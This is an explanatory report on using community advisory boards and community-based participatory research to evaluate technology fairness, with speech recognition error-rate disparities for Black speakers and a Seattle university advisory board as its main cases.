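# Community Advisory Boards and Community-Based Participatory Research in Evaluating the Fairness of Technology

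## What fairness evaluations measure, and where community methods come from

A fairness evaluation tests whether a technology works worse for some groups of people than for others, or harms them more. Engineers and academics often run these evaluations alone, choosing the groups, the task and the measure, and deciding how large a gap has to be before it matters. Two methods bring members of the affected groups into those choices. A community advisory board is a standing group of community members, or of people from organisations that serve them, that advises researchers throughout one or more projects. In community-based participatory research (CBPR), community members share decisions with researchers at every stage, from choosing the question to publishing the results. The methods overlap because many CBPR projects use an advisory board. Participatory design is a related tradition for making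 technology rather than studying it, in which designers work with the people who will use the product or live with its effects.

### Counting errors in speech recognition

Automatic speech recognition, the software behind captions, dictation and voice assistants, is a good place to see what experts can measure without anyone's help. The evaluator collects recordings of speakers from different groups, gets a careful human transcript of each, runs the same audio through the software and counts the differences. The standard measure is the word error rate:

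word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word the speaker didn't say. Suppose someone says "please tell my sister that the bus leaves at nine", which is ten words, and the machine writes "please tell my sister the boss leaves at about nine". It has dropped "that", replaced "bus" with "boss" and added "about". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 0.30, or 30%. Dropping "that" raises the error rate as much as replacing "bus", although only the second error changes the meaning.

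To evaluate fairness, researchers calculate this rate separately for each group. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, did so for five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut existing interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers into snippets, 2,141 for each group, and matched the two sets on age, gender and length. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Even the best system overall, Microsoft's, had rates of 0.27 and 0.15, while the worst, Apple's, had rates of 0.45 and 0.23. The disparity was larger among the worst transcripts. If an error rate above 0.5 makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, against 1.6% of the white speakers'.

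The team also looked for the cause of the gap, and its results suggested a problem in the acoustic model, the component that links sounds to words. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Vocabulary did not explain it, since 98 to 99% of the words each group spoke appeared somewhere in the systems' output. Grammar did not seem to explain it either. Outsiders could not inspect the commercial language models, so the team tested public ones instead, and these predicted Black speakers' words somewhat better on average. Experts are well suited to this kind of analysis, and a community board would probably have added little to the calculations.

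Those results are now out of date because the products have changed. More recently, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset of roughly 26,000 recordings of US speakers reading prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model on this dataset, had an error rate of 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. For Whisper-large-v3, the rates were 9.4% and 10.2%, with overlapping margins of error.

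Whisper is clearly fairer than Qwen by the ratio of Black to white error rates, but a Black user would get fewer mistakes from Qwen. Whisper's near-parity also depends on the choice of comparison, since its error rate for Asian speakers was 3.3%, about a third of the rate for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly advise reporting both the absolute rates and the relative gap, but someone still has to decide which measure to use when they favor different models.

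The drop from 35% to 8.5% does not measure progress either, because Koenecke's speakers were talking in interviews, while Fair-Speech contains only prompted speech. Recent papers can also rely on older tests. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported average error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers on four commercial systems, but they tested the systems in 2022, on 16 people reading word lists.

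A gap can also widen without anyone noticing. Engineers often shrink a model so that it needs less computing power, sometimes by deleting some of the network's layers, which is a form of pruning. They usually then check the overall error rate. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed the top two of 32 layers from the part of a research system that processes the audio, and retrained the connection to the rest. The overall error rate improved slightly, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. They were the only group with a significant rise, and anyone checking only the overall rate would have missed it. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. On smaller versions of the same system, the first cut made the overall error rate visibly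 worse, so the damage was harder to miss.

### What an error rate leaves out

Separate error rates for each group show differences that an overall rate hides, but they measure only errors in the transcript. The speaker in the invented example might repeat the sentence, try again in a more "standard" accent, give up and type, or send the message without noticing the errors, and the word error rate would be 0.30 in every case. The rate also leaves out self-blame, emotional strain and the decision to keep using the system or drop it. Liang and Wassink (2026) asked speakers about these directly in *This Wasn't Made for Me*.

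Voice software can fail before it produces a transcript. It has to judge when a person has finished talking, and it often goes by the length of the pause. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, point out that the software cuts off a person who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, even if it would have recognised every word. An evaluator who works from recordings already cut into clips will probably never see this. The same survey covers consequences that an error count doesn't capture, such as when one substituted word in a dictated medical note may be the name of a drug.

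People may also not want the system at all. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) includes surveillance and policing among the settings where speech recognition failures can hurt people. Fewer errors would remove some of that harm but would also make surveillance more effective. An engineer can't tell from error rates whether the people under surveillance would consider that an improvement.

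Experts can ask people about all this in interviews or questionnaires, but they have to know which questions to ask, how to word them, and what to do with unexpected answers. Researchers in other fields had faced this difficulty decades earlier.

### Public health, Scandinavian workplaces and AIDS trials

In public health, the standard statement of principles comes from Barbara Israel, Amy Schulz, Edith Parker and Adam Becker, whose 1998 review article appears in full, behind a two-page summary, in UC ANR's *Introduction to Community-Based Research*. They drew a line between research in a community, which is merely the place where the study happens, and research with a community, whose members influence all of it. Their term was "community-based research"; "participatory" became part of the usual name later. The eight principles, in shortened form, are:

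1. Community is a unit of identity. People belong to it through shared values, interests and a sense of connection, so a city may contain several communities or may not be one at all.
2. The work builds on strengths that are already there, such as skills, networks of trust and churches.
3. Partners collaborate in every phase: defining the problem, collecting data, interpreting results and applying them.
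4. Knowledge and action go together, for the benefit of all partners.
5. Researchers and community members learn from each other, and they attend openly to inequalities between them.
6. The process is cyclical, with partners returning to earlier steps as they learn.
7. Health means physical, mental and social well-being, and has social, economic and political causes as well as biomedical ones.
8. All partners receive the findings, in language they can understand and that respects them, and researchers consult participants before submitting anything for publication.

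The seventh principle is specific to health and needs adapting for software, while the others carry over largely unchanged. Israel and colleagues offered the principles as goals that projects meet to varying degrees, not as entry requirements, and they doubted that sharing every task was always wise. Training community members to run the statistical analysis, for instance, may take time they could spend interpreting the results. They argued for the approach partly on ethical grounds, since many communities had been studied without benefiting or hearing back about the findings. They also argued that people with lived experience of a problem know things about it that make the findings more valid.

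Participatory design started with computers. In the early 1970s the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members faced new computer systems for planning and controlling production and had no experts of their own to assess them. Workers studied the systems in their own plants and formed their own demands. In the 1980s the UTOPIA project extended workers' involvement to design. Nordic graphic workers' unions and researchers developed tools for newspaper page make-up, using mock-ups that typographers could try before the software existed. The method does not transfer as easily as its name suggests, partly because these workers had unions that could bargain with their employers, while people who use phone dictation generally have no such organisation.

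Advisory boards in medical research owe much to AIDS activists. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) held the first meeting of its AIDS Clinical Trials Group in December 1987. Members of the New York branch of the protest group ACT UP attended the seventh meeting uninvited in November 1989, and community representatives attended the eighth by invitation in March 1990, according to a timeline from the trial network IMPAACT. Read (2024), in a set of slides, dates the first funding for a community advisory board to 1989. Washington University's *What is a Community Advisory Board or "CAB"?* gives 1988 as the founding year of the board at its own trial unit, so at least one board seems to have existed before that funding.

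ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* called for the AIDS community to be an equal partner, with "full voting members of every decision-making body" in the federal AIDS programme. A second federal programme, which funded community-based AIDS research from 1989, required its research units to keep community boards, but their role was only to give advice and pass on community preferences. Cox, Rouff and colleagues (1998) surveyed 267 members of these boards at 17 units. Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID and took a good deal of public criticism from the activists, later called their input "invaluable" to designing trials that suited participants and still produced good data. His comment, from a memoir that Read quotes, is one official's recollection rather than a measurement of the activists' influence. The advisory model lasted, and by 2023 every HIV trial network that NIAID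 funds had a community advisory board or working group, according to HANC, which coordinates the networks.

### Advice and control

Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is a well-known scale that captures the difference between giving advice and having a vote. It sorts participation into eight rungs according to how much power citizens have over the outcome. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in the US government's Model Cities programme, and she used examples from urban renewal and anti-poverty schemes.

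| Rung | What citizens have | Arnstein's group |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full managerial power | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the decision-making seats | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | The ability to negotiate and make trade-offs | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A right to advise, while officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that they count | Tokenism |
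| 3. Informing | Information, usually flowing one way | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | A seat on a rubber-stamp committee | Nonparticipation |

Arnstein ranks advisory boards low. They are her main example of manipulation, in which officials "educated" committee members and then presented them as proof of grassroots support. They also appear under placation, where members may advise for as long as they like but officials keep the right to judge the advice. Tokenism, in this sense, means including people without giving them influence over decisions.

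Questionnaires are little better. Arnstein classed attitude surveys as consultation and quoted a woman tired of answering them, who said, "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions". Arnstein also pointed out that surveys had repeatedly found that poor housewives most wanted small playgrounds for their children, but most of the women had answered without knowing what other options they had. If they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A survey that asks people how to improve a voice assistant could easily have the same problem if it never mentions the option of not having one.

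Consultation could still change a plan. In Denver, professional planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The ladder therefore measures who holds the power to decide, and officials may listen to residents even on a low rung. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder also simplifies in other ways, since neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs.

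People can have three roles in a fairness evaluation. A research participant supplies data, by reading sentences aloud or answering a questionnaire, and has no say over what the researchers ask. The Black speakers in Koenecke's study had even less involvement, because the evaluation reused interviews they had given to linguists for another purpose. A board member advises on the study itself, and a research partner shares in the decisions. In *Community Advisory Boards in Community-Based Participatory Research*, Newman, Andrews and colleagues (2011) distinguish the last two roles by what happens to a suggestion. Researchers may accept or reject an adviser's suggestions, whereas partners raise issues and settle them jointly with the researchers. Newman, Andrews and colleagues write that board members in CBPR ideally act as partners, but that researchers often treat them as advisers.

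So a group's title is a poor guide to how much power its members have, and people can move between roles. Newman and colleagues describe a South Carolina project in which people with spinal cord injuries took part in a study of what helps or hinders wheelchair users in community life. Some of them then formed a board, which shares decisions about how the research runs and who owns what it produces. In Milwaukee, community organisations joined the planning of a tai chi programme before the researchers had applied for the grant. Salihu, Hallisy and colleagues (2025), in *A Community Advisory Board's Role in Disseminating Tai Chi Prime*, describe the board members as co-researchers, and three of the article's eight authors give the board as their affiliation. Both boards are closer to what Arnstein calls partnership than to what she calls placation.

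Both are also health projects, as is typical. Participatory design developed alongside workplace computing, but computing researchers were late to adopt standing advisory boards. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have counted the boards. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech recognition for speakers of African American English and similar varieties. They classed 31 as machine learning or language processing, 11 as human-computer interaction and 2 as linguistics, and found a shortage of work built on community agency and accountability to the people affected. A documented exception is a Black community advisory board in Seattle that reviewed a questionnaire about speech recognition.

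## How a community advisory board is formed and run

Jay Cunningham set up the Seattle board in 2023, while he was a doctoral student in Human Centered Design and Engineering at the University of Washington. He searched the computing literature for guidance on running such a board, found nothing he could use, and turned to fields such as public health and social work. He may have missed something, but Cooper, Horne and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 computing papers on participatory research with communities and similarly concluded that their field still lacked a systematic understanding of what this work involves.

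Public health has more guidance, though much of it comes from experience. Newman and colleagues searched the health literature from 2000 to 2009 and found few articles devoted to how boards develop and function. They combined these with what they had learned at their own centre in South Carolina, where about half of the 45 projects had a board. Their article is good evidence of what experienced people do, but it offers little evidence that one rule works better than another, because they did not compare boards run under different rules.

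### Choosing the community

The first decision is whom the board should speak for. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), a proposal for collecting recordings of queer speakers, puts this step before setting the project's goals so that community members can help set them. Its first questions are whom the project will serve, and then who might be left out and why. For instance, Queer in AI, a network of queer AI researchers, would be a convenient place to recruit, but its members come mainly from the Global North and mostly speak English. Reaching out to queer groups elsewhere might help.

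The second question matters because the usual definitions of a board emphasize what its members have in common. According to NYU CTSI's *Developing Meaningful Engagement of Community Partners in Research* (2025), board members share an identity, history, language and culture. A researcher who took that literally would recruit people who resemble one another, and could easily end up with a board whose members rarely disagree.

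In Seattle, the department defined the community through organisations. An eligible organisation had to be a non-profit based in the Seattle area, with a mission of serving, empowering or representing local Black residents and at least two years of community engagement. Its representatives had to be 18 or older. These rules are easy to check, but they exclude minors and Black residents with no tie to such an organisation. They also don't require anyone to speak African American English, the variety at the centre of Cunningham's speech recognition research. That omission was reasonable for a board meant to advise on many technologies, but it matters more when the board reviews questions about how software handles Black speech.

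Researchers also have to decide whether they need a new board. Cunningham asked the department's chair and outreach manager what already existed, and learned of one external board that advised on matters like the curriculum and job placement. It included community representatives but had no role in research. Newman and colleagues write that researchers can also ask to join an existing community group and form a working group inside it. They suspect that such partnerships last longer, but found little written about them. In one of their own projects, a community diabetes coalition in Charleston and Georgetown applied for a federal grant in 1999 and asked the university to lead the work.

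### Finding members

Newman and colleagues advise working out what expertise the study needs before considering specific members. Their centre drew up a "potential member matrix", a table of possible organisations with columns for their reputation and achievements, the resources they could contribute, their self-interest and their possible conflicts. Staff then interviewed candidates by telephone and in person, and followed personal invitations with letters to the organisations. The columns on self-interest and conflicts are useful because a group that runs computer classes, for example, may know a great deal about digital exclusion but also have a reason to recommend more computer classes. These columns are also the easiest to skip, since asking a respected local charity what it stands to gain can seem rude.

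The Seattle team began looking for candidate organisations in spring 2023. Cunningham had recruited six students to help, and they drew up a list from their own knowledge, word of mouth and internet searches, comparing each organisation's mission with the board's. The resulting 12 included the Africatown Community Land Trust, the young professionals' branch of the Urban League, an AIDS organisation and a technology coalition run by the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington. Two of the 12 were state government bodies, which seems to conflict with the rule about non-profits.

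The team sent emails, published a web page and held an information session, which leaders of six Black-led organisations attended. It invited 12 organisations to apply and received eight applications for up to five places. Each successful organisation could send one or two people, so a full board would have had five to ten members. This fits the advice Newman and colleagues pass on, that new partnerships should start with a few organisations that local people already respect.

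Cunningham attributes the high response rate, eight applications from 12 invitations, to his relationships with the groups. He had been a member, volunteer or acquaintance of some of them for up to three years, and believes their leaders wanted to work with him because they knew him, rather than because he was an academic. He expected the students to earn trust separately, by volunteering or turning up. A researcher new to a city can't build such relationships quickly, and recruiting through them tends to favour groups that already get on with the researcher.

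An advocacy group can substitute for some of those relationships. Health researchers in Colorado who were designing an information app for transgender people set up their board with One Colorado, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation. *Community Engagement in Research and Design of a Transgender Health Information Resource* describes a board made up of transgender people, parents and clinicians. *A Transgender Health Information Resource*, an article on the same project, reports that the board had 20 members, 12 of them "community members" and eight from the research team. Of the 12, seven were transgender or gender-diverse, four were parents of transgender adolescents and three were clinicians, with some people in more than one category. Parents and clinicians have relevant knowledge, but a reader told only that 60% of the board were "community members" would probably assume that it included more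 transgender people.

### Agreeing terms

Once people agree to join, both sides need to know what they have agreed to. Newman and colleagues recommend discussing the role and then recording it in a signed letter of commitment. Their diabetes coalition goes further by having each partner organisation sign, and renegotiate every year, a document with the university that sets out its role and scope of work.

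The Seattle board used a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that states what each partner intends to give, receive and decide but is not legally binding. The department wrote a template. Cunningham then met representatives of each organisation online to revise it, and both sides signed electronically. It had seven parts:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The purpose of the work and the names of the partners |
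| The department, the university and their commitments | The department's values, mission and vision |
| Involvement, responsibilities and timelines | The scope of the work, its schedule and structure, and who does what |
| Asks and gains | What the organisation wants from the department |
| Compensation, decisions and conflict resolution | Payment, how the partners make decisions and how they settle disputes |
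| Modification and termination | How to change the agreement or end it |
| Acknowledgement | Signatures |

The fourth part is the most unusual because it let the organisation choose what to ask for in return, whereas research consent forms typically tell people what the researchers want from them and what they will get for it. The template's example was a request for the university to become a "data-partner", which would collect and analyse figures on how digital equity programmes affect Black residents of Seattle and King County. That could be worth more to a small charity than a fee, but it could also cost the department far more. Because the agreement was non-binding, an organisation whose request went unmet could complain, renegotiate or leave, but could not force the department to deliver.

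Signing with organisations is also practical because an organisation can replace a representative who changes jobs. But if the organisation has taken no position on a technology such as voice assistants, it is less clear whom the representative speaks for.

After the memorandum, representatives also had to complete forms from the university's Human Subjects Division, which oversees research on people, because the board was itself part of a study. Cunningham wanted to learn whether advisory boards could work in technology research, so the sessions also produced data. He planned to invite members to help analyse the material and write about it. The same person could therefore be a research participant, an adviser and a co-author. Members would need to know which role applied at any given moment, because someone who speaks freely as an adviser may not want to be quoted as a participant.

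### Paying members

The money came from a $60,000 Google research award, which Cunningham's CV dates to October 2022. The budget set aside $10,000 of it for the community organisations. Cunningham wanted to pay the organisations as well as the people who attended, because a charity that sends someone to a meeting loses that person's time.

If five organisations had shared the $10,000 equally, each would have received $2,000. The plan was for eight sessions of one and a half to two hours, or 12 to 16 hours in total, so each organisation would have received $125 to $167 per hour of meeting. An organisation that sent two people would have received about $63 to $83 per person per hour. Counting time spent on reading, travel and email would lower the rate further. The pay still looks decent compared with that of some other boards. The four transgender members of the board for *Experiences of Transgender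 People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study* received $50 a meeting, and they helped to write the discussion guide, recruit participants and present the data. They were also co-authors, which is useful to someone who wants a research career but perhaps not very useful to anyone else.

Newman and colleagues report that many partnerships can't pay members at all, and suggest training, public recognition, potluck dinners and letters of praise to members' employers. These are pleasant additions to a fee, but offering them in place of one would tend to select people who can afford to work for nothing.

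Even after a project agrees to pay an organisation, making the payment can also be difficult. The Seattle partners had to supply addresses and tax identification numbers before the university could send money. After a 2023 workshop of computing scholars and community advocates, the Computing Community Consortium, or CCC (2024), urged research funders to simplify payments to community partners and to allow extra time for building relationships, which a standard grant schedule may not provide.

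Members should also know who is funding the work. Google, the funder in this case, sells speech recognition, and its system was one of the five that Koenecke and colleagues tested. There is no sign that Google influenced the board's advice, but a membership matrix with a "conflicts" column could usefully include a row for the funder.

### Running the meetings

The board served for the academic year from September 2023 to June 2024 and first met in October, for an orientation. The date of that meeting has also been printed as October 2020, but this is almost certainly a mistake for 2023, because the Google award that paid for the board came two years after October 2020. The team was also still "actively pursuing partnerships" with Seattle organisations in June 2023 or later, according to a project page by Samira Shirazy, a student on the team. The page mentions Cunningham's June 2023 appointment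 as a student regent of the university.

Members chose the dates, times and places of the monthly sessions to suit their jobs. Boards whose members live far apart often meet online. *Transgender Men and Transmasculine One-on-One and Group-Delivered Empowerment for Targeted HIV Reduction*, the protocol for a digital HIV prevention trial, describes a board that met by video monthly or bimonthly and advised on matters including privacy safeguards and recruitment.

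Newman and colleagues separate a board's procedures from its principles. Procedures cover who sets the agenda, who keeps the minutes and how members treat each other, such as starting on time and letting people agree to disagree. Principles are the community's values, written down so that the board can check a research plan against them. Without principles, a board may run its meetings well but have no agreed grounds for objecting to a study.

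Members of the Seattle board wrote a set of norms together and returned to them at each meeting. They also rewrote the mission, vision and goals that the department had drafted, which took three rounds of brainstorming. That is a lot for a board with eight sessions, but a mission inherited from a university is unlikely to help members challenge that university.

The choice of who leads the board can also shift the balance. Newman and colleagues suggest one chair from the community and one from the university, or two from the community where there has been extreme inequality. Sister-to-Sister, a South Carolina project that helps women in public housing stop smoking, has a written protocol for what its co-chairs do. In Seattle, Cunningham directed the programme and prepared the sessions with the students, although the members proposed the topics. This arrangement spares busy people a lot of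 work, but it leaves the researcher in charge of the slides, reading and guest speakers, which influence the discussion in advance.

### Fixing what the board may decide

The department's description of the Seattle board lists four goals, which also appear in *Community Advisory Boards (CAB) for University Research on Technology Impacts*, a student report by Cunningham, Shirazy and colleagues. The board was to raise the voices of local Black people and organisations, examine how technology affects them, give feedback on research and build technical knowledge among community leaders. Only the third goal gives members a say over studies. They can comment on possible harms and suggest ways to reduce them, but they can't stop a study. The report calls the group an "Accountability Board" in its abstract and an advisory board elsewhere. The second name is more accurate, because members controlled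 the board's own mission and topics but only advised on the department's research.

A board with more power needs rules for making decisions. Newman and colleagues recommend matching the decision method to the stakes. One designated person can choose the typeface for a brochure. A small subcommittee can handle matters that don't need everyone, and people who find a large group intimidating may speak more freely there. Complex, high-stakes questions should go to the whole board for consensus, which need not mean unanimity. A common threshold is 70% agreement, which the Sister-to-Sister board uses.

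The effect of a 70% rule depends on who has a vote. Sister-to-Sister's board has eight members, including housing officials, people from businesses and non-profits, and lay members of the community. Six votes carry a decision, so if only two members were tenants, the other six could overrule them on a matter that affects only tenants, and the decision would still be recorded as a consensus. On a board like Colorado's, with 12 community members and eight researchers, the same rule would require 14 votes. The community members would be a majority but would need at least two researchers' votes to pass anything. Either group could block a proposal by voting together.

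The diabetes coalition uses the 70% rule to admit new members. An existing partner has to invite them, and 70% of current members have to approve. This keeps the university from filling the board with people it likes, but it also lets the founding members exclude a group they dislike.

### Boards built for a single project

Many boards exist to serve one study. James, Arniella and colleagues, in *Community ACTION Boards*, argue that such boards often end up reacting to whatever researchers bring them, one project at a time. They prefer a standing board with its own priorities, like their own in East and Central Harlem. According to Campus Compact's *Community Action Boards*, interviews with 16 current and former members suggested that the Harlem board became effective once it put action and relationships first. That is plausible, but the board was studying itself, and people who had a poor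 experience may have been harder to find.

The Seattle board falls in between. It was meant to serve a whole department and cover several technologies, but one award for speech recognition research funded it, and its term lasted one academic year.

A board for a single project can be elaborate. HoPeNET, a partnership between Howard University and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), aimed to increase African Americans' participation in clinical trials with the help of a machine learning tool. *Use of a community advisory board to build equitable algorithms* (Farmer, Osei Baah et al., 2022) describes a 24-month plan for a board of 50 African Americans, half of them community partners and half investigators. The team planned to recruit through an existing NIH community board, through flyers and institutional messages, and by asking members to suggest others.

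The plan had three phases. In the first, members would complete a survey and an interview, then draw maps of the causes that keep African Americans out of trials. Community members and investigators would draw their maps in separate workshops, so that neither group deferred to the other, and then meet to assess a combined version. In the second phase, the board would hold two-hour "bimonthly" meetings for a year, apparently one every two months, since the plan provided for six outside presenters. At each meeting, members would hear about a trial or a community health project and advise on it. Trained "ambassadors" from both groups would lead the meetings. In the six-month third phase, the researchers would use the maps, surveys and transcripts to build a tool that predicts engagement with trials.

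Equal numbers of community members and investigators, and separate workshops before the joint one, are sensible precautions that other boards could copy. The third phase is less convincing because members' experiences would supply the data for the algorithm, but the protocol describes no role for them in designing or testing it, only a promise to share the findings. That makes them closer to research participants than to partners at the stage when choices about fairness become part of the software. Fifty people who have agreed to spend a year on a research board are also an odd group to use for predicting whether other people will take part in research.

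Calvin Liang, a colleague in Cunningham's department, formed a board of transgender and gender-expansive young people from across the United States who helped design and evaluate an online sex education tool. In *Transforming Queer Health Technologies Through Community-Based Systems Design*, Liang (2023) thanks them as the "Queer Trans Advisory Board". The project's two studies covered what the tool needed to be inclusive and safe, and how it should handle privacy and security.

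These members were the people the tool was for, whereas the Seattle representatives took part through organisations and had to be adults. Seattle's method would have suited Liang's project badly, because the director of an advocacy group can't easily say what a 15-year-old would fear a parent finding on a phone. Recruiting teenagers directly is also risky, because joining such a board may reveal that someone is transgender. Liang names disclosure as one of four tensions in research with marginalised people, along with exploitation, membership and allyship. Akeiylah DeWitt, another doctoral student there, also recruited individuals, who were Seattle parents advising on technology to support child development.

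A board formed for a single project can close when the project ends, provided that everyone expected it to. Newman and colleagues' board of people with spinal cord injuries survived several gaps between grants, partly because researchers and members stayed in touch informally. They advise boards that hope to continue to plan for the end of funding before the research starts, or at the latest a year before the money runs out. A board with a term of one academic year would pass that later deadline before its first meeting. Cunningham finished his doctorate in August 2024 and later moved to Chicago. He has since been setting up a non-profit called With TrUSt, which the Social Science Research Council's *Jay Cunningham* page describes as a research coalition that Black communities will lead.

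## How communities set a project's goals and decide what counts as fair

Before testing begins in a fairness evaluation, someone picks a problem, decides whether the technology is worth building or improving, and chooses a measure of fairness. Engineers can easily skip the second step, because a team with a grant to improve a speech recogniser has little reason to ask whether improving it is worthwhile.

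### Choosing the problem

Once the Seattle board had formed, Cunningham asked its members to suggest technology topics that touched on issues in Black Seattle. He planned the research sessions around their answers instead of bringing an agenda of his own. They suggested eight:

- racial justice and technology equity
- facial recognition and surveillance of Black people
- African American Language (another name for African American English) and speech recognition
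- data equity and stewardship in Black communities
- Black health and well-being in technology
- financial technology and Black economic mobility
- generative AI and Black culture
- technology design and Black civic engagement

The grant behind the board was for speech recognition research, but speech recognition is only one of the eight topics, so the members evidently had some freedom in choosing them. Covering eight topics in about eight monthly sessions meant the board could hear people's concerns about each one but could hardly design a study of any of them.

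Cunningham may also have influenced the list. He had already done research on digital banking and speech recognition, both of which appear on it, and had often discussed his work with local people. Their interest may be genuine, but nobody can tell from the list which topics they would have raised with a stranger. The topics are also too broad to serve as goals, and whoever narrows one makes a more important decision than whoever proposed it. "Generative AI and Black culture", for example, could lead to a study of stereotypes in generated pictures, or of musicians whose style a company's software imitates.

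The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, also from Seattle, is a clearer case of community groups changing a goal that researchers had set. The city passed an ordinance on surveillance technology in 2013 and a stronger one in 2017, after a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington. The new law required the city to publish a list of its surveillance technologies and write an impact report on each. Residents could comment before the city council decided whether to approve the technology, and a working group of community representatives assessed its effects on race and social justice.

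Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* that three of the researchers had seen two weaknesses in this kind of law. A related ordinance they had studied did not address algorithmic bias, and non-specialists often did not recognise that a technology contained AI. The researchers first meant to help city governments find and audit AI systems. Their partners were the ACLU of Washington, the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans. These groups wanted something their own members could use when they met officials, so the intended user changed from a city employee to a community organiser.

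The content also changed. In the summer of 2019 the partners asked for something less technical, so the team replaced explanations of machine learning with questions about how people use a system, such as whether the operator receives training on how accurate it is. The team then paid three panels of activists, who worked on racial and social justice, immigrants' rights and the rights of formerly incarcerated people, to say what was most and least useful in the drafts. In response, it made the toolkit clearer, short enough to carry into a meeting, and more focused on harm.

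The team took longer to work out how the toolkit could help people recognise an automated decision system. They drew a flowchart, but its yes-or-no questions didn't always fit the technologies, so they eventually added a fill-in-the-blank worksheet that lets people describe the parts of a system in their own words. The finished toolkit contains a definition of AI, the flowchart, the worksheet and a list of questions for officials and vendors. The team tested it with screen readers but could not find the money to translate it.

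This is good evidence that the groups influenced the toolkit, but it doesn't show whether the toolkit influenced any city. The ACLU was also an unusually strong partner because it helped fund the project and later paid for more work, including a graphic designer. A small charity on a university's board can make the same suggestions, but without that financial leverage over the researchers.

In an earlier article on the same project, *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, Katell and colleagues (2020) concluded that many useful steps towards fairer systems are not technical. They also found that community organisations got more value from material made for their own locality than from material that would "scale" to other places. This is awkward for researchers, because a guide to one city's ordinance is much harder to publish than a general method.

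Researchers and residents can also want different things from the same meeting. *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* (Harrington, Erete and Piper, 2019) drew on two series of workshops with Black and Latino residents of a Midwestern US city, one on health and one on civic engagement. Designers often begin a workshop with "blue-sky" thinking, in which people imagine solutions without worrying about cost or feasibility. People who live with violence, poverty or poor health may have come for something practical, and may go home frustrated if the workshop produces only ideas that nobody can carry out.

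Harrington and colleagues attribute the trouble partly to researchers bringing their own idea of what counts as creative, not to any lack of imagination among the residents. They describe four sources of tension: distrust left by past research abuses, difficulty gaining access to a community, materials and activities that put participants off, and the risk of harming people by asking for their full personal stories. These are researchers' reflections on their own workshops, so they are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

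Asking people what they need now also has a drawback. Arnstein's example of the housewives who asked for playgrounds suggests that people choose from the options they know about, so a researcher who rules out speculative ideas might hear only requests for small improvements. Researchers would probably do better to present several realistic options, with costs, including some that residents may not have considered. For a city's telephone information line, these could include a better speech recogniser, a keypad menu or more human operators.

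### Deciding whether to build it

Two of those three options involve no speech recognition, and researchers rarely give communities that much choice. Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, searched a major computing library for research on designing health AI with the public and found 167 articles, of which 14 met their criteria. They found only a small body of work that involved racially minoritised groups in deciding what the tools should do, or whether anyone should create them. All four authors gave Google as their affiliation, so they are unlikely to be hostile to AI in general.

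The word "bias" may be part of the reason. As Katell and colleagues point out, if people describe a harm as algorithmic bias, more accurate data sounds like the solution, and they may never ask whether anyone should use the technology. For example, better training photographs might correct the bias in a camera system that misidentifies Black residents, and the police would then have a system that identifies them reliably.

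The argument for refusing to improve speech recognition has the same form. If software transcribed African American English well, the police could use it to search the recorded conversations of Black suspects quickly and cheaply. Software that recognises African American English could also reveal a speaker's race to an employer, whose hiring software might then give the applicant a lower score. While recruiting for and running his studies, Cunningham encountered concerns of this kind and the fear that companies or individual users would appropriate Black speech.

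The argument also depends on who controls the data. Someone who records sentences to improve captions usually can't stop a later owner of the recordings from using them for something else, so the most dependable time to object is before recording. Cunningham therefore defends a community's right to withhold its knowledge, labour and cultural practices. The same concern applies to fairness evaluations, because a developer can use a published gap in error rates to decide which speakers to collect more data from.

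A community may also want some speech to stay unrecognised even in a system it otherwise welcomes. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, call this "productive non-recognition" and give privacy, cultural protocol and resistance to surveillance as reasons. Privacy is also a concern for queer speakers. According to *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, most speech datasets record the speaker's gender, which is unremarkable for most people but "outs" a non-binary speaker. A public collection of queer voices could make its contributors easier to target, and developers have already tried to build "gaydar" software to identify queer people.

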